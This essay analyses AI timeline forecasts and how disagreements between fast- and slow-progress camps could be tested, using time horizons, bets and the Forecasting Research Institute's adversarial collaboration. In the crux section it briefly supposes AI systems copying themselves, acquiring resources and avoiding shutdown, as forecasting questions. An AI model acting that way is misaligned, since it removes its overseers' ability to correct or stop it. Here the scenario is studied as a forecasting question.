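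Coding uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up programmers, was one of the quantities the forecast overestimated. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog found it odd that uplift had fallen behind the forecast while time horizons had not, and doubted the data. Apart from the results of METR's timed trial, almost all uplift figures came from people's own impressions, and reports for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700%. The forecast relies heavily on uplift, so an overall grade of 65% is less precise than it looks.

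### Good updating or weak models

Changing a forecast is not a fault in itself. If the authors had moved their dates later every time, we could have predicted the next revision, and they should have made it already. We would expect people who respond to news to move their dates in both directions.

Their size is a better test. Suppose a forecaster is uncertain about a date, with a standard deviation of σ₀ years before some news arrives and σ₁ years afterwards. If the forecaster is consistent, then on average:

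sum of squared revisions = σ₀² − σ₁²

If the standard deviation falls from four years to three, the right-hand side is 16 − 9 = 7. If the forecast moves three years later and then three years earlier, the left-hand side is 9 + 9 = 18. Swings that large make sense only for a forecaster who started out very uncertain and has learned a great deal, for example one whose standard deviation fell from five years to 2.6. Any single forecaster can exceed the average by chance, but frequent large reversals suggest that the stated uncertainty was too small or that the forecaster was reacting to noise.

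The December revision came mostly from a new model, in which AI speeds up research less before it can automate all coding. Because changing the model required no new events in the world, the revision is evidence that the earlier model was weak and that the forecasters were willing to correct it. The April revision was based more on data. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at 4 to 4.5 months.

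The record is mixed by those standards. The authors publish their reasoning and grade themselves, which few forecasters on any side do. But their model's output can move by three years when they reconsider one assumption, so it cannot support confidence in a particular year. This applies to their forecast for 2027 as much as to the later dates it replaced. Other forecasters changed their dates too. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* covers the general shift and lists soaring revenue and METR's graph among the causes, alongside AI's continuing failure to run a business. When many forecasters react to the same chart, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the chart itself.

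### How much the record can support

Since 2021, forecasters have underestimated AI test scores more often than they have overestimated them. Results on MATH, MMLU, the Olympiad and METR's tasks all improved because a few companies trained larger models and then taught them to reason. Because these results share the same causes, they count as two or three successes for the trend forecasters, not as a separate success for each benchmark.

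These forecasts are also a selected sample. Readers still discuss Kokotajlo's 2021 essay because it turned out well, and nobody has counted the scenarios from that year that turned out badly. Critics of trend forecasting choose their examples too, as do its defenders when they cite the forecasts that solar power would level off. Contests with fixed questions avoid this problem, so the tournament and the 2025 survey deserve more weight than any individual's best prediction.

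A forecasting method's success over one or two years is also little evidence of how it will do over the next twenty. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks. *The Customer Is the Builder* tests the earlier trend in METR's horizons against later models and warns that such a check "cannot validate the future path". If growth stops next year, a forecast of no change will become more accurate than one that extends the trend, and we could not have learned this from any 2025 result.

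The size of past errors is useful for forecasting the next year, though. The 207-day trend missed by a factor of about four in under 12 months. Extending Opus 4.6's 12 hours at one doubling every four months gives 96 hours in February 2027. An error of the same size in either direction would put the result between 24 and 384 hours, or between three working days and more than nine working weeks. Even the low end is twice Opus 4.6's 12 hours. This range comes from a single test, so the true uncertainty could be larger.

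## How the disagreement can be tested

Many past forecasts are hard to grade because they leave out a necessary detail. Schrittwieser gave no success rate for his eight-hour working day, and Marcus didn't say whether programming counts as a very narrow use. A fair test needs a measure that both sides accept, a date, a threshold and a named judge. Both sides must also write down their probabilities beforehand, and these must differ, because a result that both sides considered equally likely can't favour either of them.

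The measure has to specify the kind of task and the success rate, because otherwise two people could bet on "AI's time horizon" and both claim to have won. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026 AI will have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. For the same kind of work at 90% success, the forecast is hours or days.

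Forecasts can also be hard to test because their thresholds are poorly placed or their judges lack information. When Cotra graded her 2026 forecasts for Planned Obsolescence, she concluded that she had set her two milestones for AI films too close together, because making one coherent four-minute scene may be most of the difficulty of making a long film. She consulted two AI models about her visual-novel milestone, and their assessment was that AI had probably reached it, since several games on sale were advertised as almost entirely AI-made. Cotra suspects that people revised most of those games far more than her forecast allowed. A judge would have to see how the games were made to settle this.

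### How much one result can show

Suppose Ana and Ben agree to use the 80% time horizon on OpenAI's real research tasks, and take Naam's estimate of 16 minutes as its value for October 2026. Ana expects it to double every 4 months and Ben every 12, so for October 2027 Ana predicts 128 minutes and Ben 32. Both assume that their errors, measured in doublings, follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one, so each sees about a two-thirds chance that the result will be within a factor of two of their own prediction.

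The likelihood ratio compares how probable the result was under each forecast. If the horizon grows by x doublings, the ratio in Ana's favour is:

e^(−(x − 3)²/2) ÷ e^(−(x − 1)²/2) = e^(2(x − 2))

| Result in October 2027 | Doublings | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 16 min | 0 | 55 to 1 for Ben |
| 32 min | 1 | 7.4 to 1 for Ben |
| 64 min | 2 | Favours neither |
| 128 min | 3 | 7.4 to 1 for Ana |
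| 256 min | 4 | 55 to 1 for Ana |

An observer multiplies their earlier odds by this ratio. If the result is 128 minutes, someone who gave Ana a 20% chance of being right should raise it to 65%, and someone who gave her 80% should raise it to 97%. The two observers would still disagree. The result could also mislead them by chance. Even if Ana is right about the trend, there is a 16% chance that the result will be below 64 minutes and favour Ben.

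The ratio depends heavily on the size of the errors. If their standard deviation is two doublings, a result of 128 minutes favours Ana by only 1.6 to 1. Errors that large are realistic, since METR's 207-day trend missed by nearly two doublings in under a year.

A second year would make the test much stronger. Ana would then predict 17 hours and Ben 64 minutes, a gap of four doublings instead of two. If each year adds an independent error of one doubling, a result that matched Ana's prediction would favour her by 55 to 1.

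### What the two camps agree on

In July 2025 Sayash Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a workshop held by the think tank CSET. They spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. Carlini then drafted a joint statement with Kapoor, Larsen, Narayanan, Kokotajlo and Lifland. Asterisk published it in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

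They define "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply. Both camps expect AI to remain a normal technology until shortly before then. Both also accept that nothing would be normal if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within a decade. Some of their shared claims have dates, and others can already be compared with events:

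| Shared claim | Date | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI may match human experts on every benchmark in the GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 reports, and possibly on ARC-AGI-3 | 2027 or 2028 | Much closer; the ARC-AGI-3 record is 62.7% on the Standard harness |
| AI may still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website | End of 2029 | Open |
| AI will not discover new science independently | Early 2029 | In doubt, since AI agents have settled open questions in mathematics |
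| Automating part of AI research will speed up progress, but not dramatically | Until strong AGI | METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has doubled, mostly because of AI |

As written, the claims about benchmarks and flights can hardly be wrong. The six authors say only that saturated benchmarks are "possible" and that an AI that can't book a flight would not surprise them much, and they give no probability for either. Testing the claim about science requires deciding whether a proof counts as science and how much human help is allowed, and testing the claim about research requires deciding whether twice as fast is "dramatic".

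A clear result on any of these would also leave both camps' views unchanged, because they made the same claim. They disagree about what the results mean. Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that benchmarks resemble professional work, expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. *AI 2027* accepts that benchmarks overstate usefulness but considers the gap smaller, and it treats some research benchmarks as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

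They also disagree about how long the failures will last. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, think developers will fix flaws such as unreliable flight booking, plausibly within five years and probably within ten. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer. In the statement, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively. Narayanan and Kapoor don't believe that a laboratory can build strong AGI without a long period of learning from real use.

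Narayanan and Kapoor say their view will have been proved wrong if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the decade. But that evidence would come too late to help anyone prepare. The six authors recognised this and wrote that they were working on measures that could distinguish the two futures sooner.

### What Cotra and Narayanan would accept as evidence

In April 2025, Cotra asked Narayanan for earlier signs in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation about his claim that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. He argues that AI has to learn to handle unusual cases, and that much of this learning has to happen in real organisations, where mistakes have serious consequences and people are reluctant to be test subjects.

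Narayanan admitted that this claim is too broad for an ordinary yes-or-no forecasting question. He proposed testing whole worldviews instead. Each side would choose a set of indicators and say what it expects, and people would then judge which worldview fits the data better. This avoids relying on one narrow question, but it gives the judges much more discretion, so the choice of judges matters even more.

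They discussed several possible observations, most of them suggested by Cotra, and Narayanan agreed that each would be strong evidence against his view:

- AI trained mostly on games and simulations turns out to be good at open-ended real tasks.
- A small team builds an agent that can reliably shop or plan a wedding, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell.
- A general assistant that can send emails and book flights works well enough, without special setup, that he would want to use it.
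- AI companies give their own systems broad authority, such as leading teams, making purchasing decisions and moving large sums of money.

Cotra instead thinks agents are unreliable because they lack a few general abilities, above all noticing their own mistakes and learning from few examples. If those abilities reached human level, reliability could improve suddenly, without years of collecting data in each industry. Narayanan thought this unlikely but not impossible. A useful experiment would give an agent a handful of examples of a new job and measure how many more it needs to become reliable. Cotra had looked for a good benchmark of this kind but found none, because outsiders rarely know what a model has already seen in training.

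A dependable assistant would be strong evidence against Narayanan's view, but the lack of one would be only weak evidence against Cotra's, because she worries that companies will put most of their effort into using AI for AI research and neglect products that would be much easier to build later. In that case, ordinary life would change little at first and then a great deal within a short time.

The fourth observation would be more informative to both, and METR's assessment of Anthropic was a step towards collecting it. METR found that AI mostly assisted researchers, a role well short of the authority they had in mind. Narayanan said he would substantially change his views if AI had such authority, and he supported rules that would let outsiders see whether it does.

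### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

Some sceptics distrust any forecast of this kind. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects* (2026), the writer deBoer says he will take extreme claims about AI seriously only "when you can show them to me now". Later events can't prove that rule wrong because it makes no prediction, but a wager requires a sceptic to make one.

In the most detailed wager on AI's abilities, Gary Marcus bet against Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which they published on 30 December 2024, lists ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027.

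| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Follow a new film; understand a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Human expert | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The best humans | Write Pulitzer-quality books; write Oscar-quality screenplays; make Nobel-quality discoveries; convert published proofs into a form a computer can check |

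The terms meet most of the conditions for a fair test. A panel chosen by Marcus and Brundage will decide the result and can take months. The panel should judge whether each task is feasible at modest cost, about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Ten separate systems, each built for one task, would not count. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks such as cooking so that the result wouldn't depend on robotics. After a mathematician raised concerns, they clarified the proof task, which now requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas.

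If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice, and if Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. The bet is therefore attractive to Brundage only if he is more than 91% sure of winning (20 ÷ 22), and to Marcus if he sees more than a 9% chance that AI will fall short. Readers can infer a lot about Brundage's confidence from these odds but almost nothing about Marcus's, as both men warned. The incentive is also weaker than it appears, because both promised to donate their share whoever wins, and the winner only gets to choose where the money goes.

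The threshold is a bigger problem. Brundage needs AI to do at least one of the books, the screenplays and the Nobel-quality discoveries, because only seven other tasks are on the list. Marcus would therefore win even if AI could do every listed task that an ordinary adult or an expert can do, and in that case his win would be poor evidence that progress had been slow.

In January 2025, the 54 participants in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. Yet forecasters on the same site gave a 99% chance that AI would reliably answer questions about a novel before 2030, and a 90% chance that it would manage the proof task by then. They seem to have doubted the deadline and the hardest tasks more than AI's eventual ability to do the others.

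Marcus also predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. The bet itself runs a year longer. Progress in 2026 on unfamiliar games and machine-checked proofs has helped Brundage's side, but there is no comparable evidence that AI can write a Pulitzer-quality book.

### A method for choosing the questions

Marcus and Brundage chose their tasks by judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to measure which questions are worth asking. In April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration on the chance that AI will cause human extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilisation by 2100. In this format, people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds.

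The institute recruited 11 people who were concerned about this risk and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, debated online and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. They and the researchers produced about 250 possible cruxes, most of which would be settled by 2030. The researchers turned 33 of these into questions for quick forecasts and asked for longer forecasts on the four most promising.

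Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), ranked the questions by two measures. The value of information is how much someone expects the answer to change their own forecast. If P is the present forecast, c is the chance that the answer is yes, and P₁ and P₀ are the forecasts after a yes and a no, their examples fit this formula:

value of information = H(P) − [c × H(P₁) + (1 − c) × H(P₀)]

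Here H(p) = −p × log p − (1 − p) × log(1 − p), which measures the uncertainty in a yes-or-no forecast. It is zero when the forecaster is certain and highest at 50%. In one of their examples, Alice sees a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI will try to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her forecast of catastrophe would rise to 28% if AI tried this by then and fall to 15.7% if it didn't. On average, learning the answer would reduce her uncertainty about catastrophe by only about 2%. Even so, this would have been among the better questions for the concerned group.

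The other measure, the value of discrimination, is how much the answer is expected to narrow the disagreement between two people. A question that would make both people more worried by the same amount can score well on the first measure but badly on this one. A question about an event that would surprise everyone also scores poorly if nobody thinks the event is likely.

The best question for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could replicate on its own, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. A typical pair of opponents was 22.7 percentage points apart, and the answer was expected to reduce that gap to about 21.5. Questions about whether AI would raise American economic growth above 4% a year, or write academic articles and popular apps on its own, were weak cruxes.

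Opinions moved little during the project. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to new public and political attention to AI rather than to the sceptics' arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle to agreement.

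Part of the explanation is mathematical. A consistent forecaster who gives an event a 0.1% chance can't also see more than a 10% chance of later raising that to 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* adds that if one question could greatly reduce a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already. The groups also had very different expectations of the distant future. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force determining what happens was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

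These results concern a catastrophe by 2100. Evidence may still settle a dispute about the pace of progress, because AI's time horizon in 2027 is much more informative about 2030 than about 2100. But the results are a reason to ask both sides how they would respond to a piece of evidence before anyone spends years waiting for it.

### What can spoil a test

A benchmark that becomes too easy can't distinguish two forecasts that are both above its limit. Suppose the tasks in Ana and Ben's test were too short to measure horizons beyond 32 minutes. The judge could then report only "at least 32 minutes". Ana had given that result a 98% chance and Ben 50%, so it would favour her by no more than 2 to 1, however capable the models were.

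Changing definitions are harder to notice. GPT-5's horizon rose by about a third when METR changed its task suite, though the model was the same. A measure can also change without anyone redefining it. Cotra discussed a proposal to track the share of software problems on GitHub that AI solves instead of people. Once AI can handle one kind of problem, people will give it all problems of that kind, leaving humans with the ones AI can't solve. The share then no longer refers to a fixed level of difficulty. Judges can avoid this by keeping the tasks fixed or, if they have to replace some, by testing the same models on both versions.

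Forecasters must also say whether unreleased models count. If companies start holding back their best models for four months longer than before, the public record will fall one doubling behind Ana's trend. She would see 64 minutes instead of 128, and evidence that should have favoured her by 7.4 to 1 would favour neither side. Counting internal models solves that problem, but companies can withhold the results, as the redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic showed. Forecasters could partly fix this by naming a judge who has access and must publish a verdict on a question agreed in advance.

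Deliberate pauses cause a different kind of error. Suppose AI companies stop training new models for six of the 12 months in Ana and Ben's test, and progress otherwise follows Ana's trend exactly. The horizon then doubles one and a half times and reaches 45 minutes. By the original forecasts, this result favours Ben by 2.7 to 1, although Ana was right about how fast AI improves when companies are training it.

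Ana could have made her forecast conditional on no pause, so that a pause would cancel the bet. Or she and Ben could adjust their predictions for the lost months, to 45 and 23 minutes. The same result would then favour Ana, but by only 1.6 to 1, because they had half as long to observe a difference. A pause therefore weakens the evidence even when forecasters account for it correctly.

Pauses were easier to ignore in 2023, when the median participants in the adversarial collaboration gave a six-month pause a chance of 5% or less. The public calls in 2026 for AI companies to slow down make ignoring them riskier. Forecasters can instead condition on there being no pause, but that condition can itself change the forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues note that when people forecast what will follow from a new AI regulation, they also consider why it passed, which may be that AI had become alarming.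 Similarly, companies are more likely to pause after a model becomes dangerously capable, so a year without a pause is more likely to be a year of modest progress. A forecast of progress in such years should therefore be lower than a forecast of what would happen if nobody could pause.

Whether a pause excuses a missed forecast depends on what was forecast. A pause is weak evidence about how fast AI can improve, so it can excuse a missed forecast of that speed. But a forecast that AI would transform the economy by a certain date was also a prediction about what companies and governments would do, so it is wrong if a pause delays the transformation past that date.

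### Five indicators for the end of 2027

The table gives one indicator for each of the five questions on which forecasters disagree. Thresholds marked † are illustrative and don't come from any published forecast. Those in the first three rows are based on comparing a doubling time of four months with one of 12 months. If errors are about one doubling, a result at either threshold would favour one side by roughly 4 to 1 or more. Those in the other two rows are rougher judgements.

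Three of the indicators have weaknesses. The reliability row uses an 80% success rate, which is far too low for unsupervised work, so it should be combined with a direct trial. If an assistant booked 300 varied flights without a mistake, we could be 95% confident that its failure rate was below about 1%. The economic indicator is the least useful for separating the two camps because both expect AI to spread gradually until strong AGI, according to Asterisk's joint statement. For self-acceleration, a gain between the two thresholds would be consistent with a single lasting increase in Anthropic's pace.

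| Question | Indicator | Recent value | Favours fast change | Favours slow change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the curve | Doubling time of METR's 50% horizon during 2027 | 3.6 months, as reported in November 2026 | 4.5 months or less† | 9 months or more† |
| Real work | 80% horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | 16 minutes (Naam's estimate) | 2 hours or more† | 50 minutes or less† |
| Reliability | 80% horizon on METR's tasks | About 4 hours (Claude Mythos Preview) | 60 hours or more† | 30 hours or less† |
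| Economic effect | Share of firms in McKinsey's survey that report any effect on operating profit | 37% | 50% or more† | 40% or less† |
| Self-acceleration | Gain in Anthropic's capability index during 2027 | About 29 points a year | 45 points or more† | 20 points or less† |
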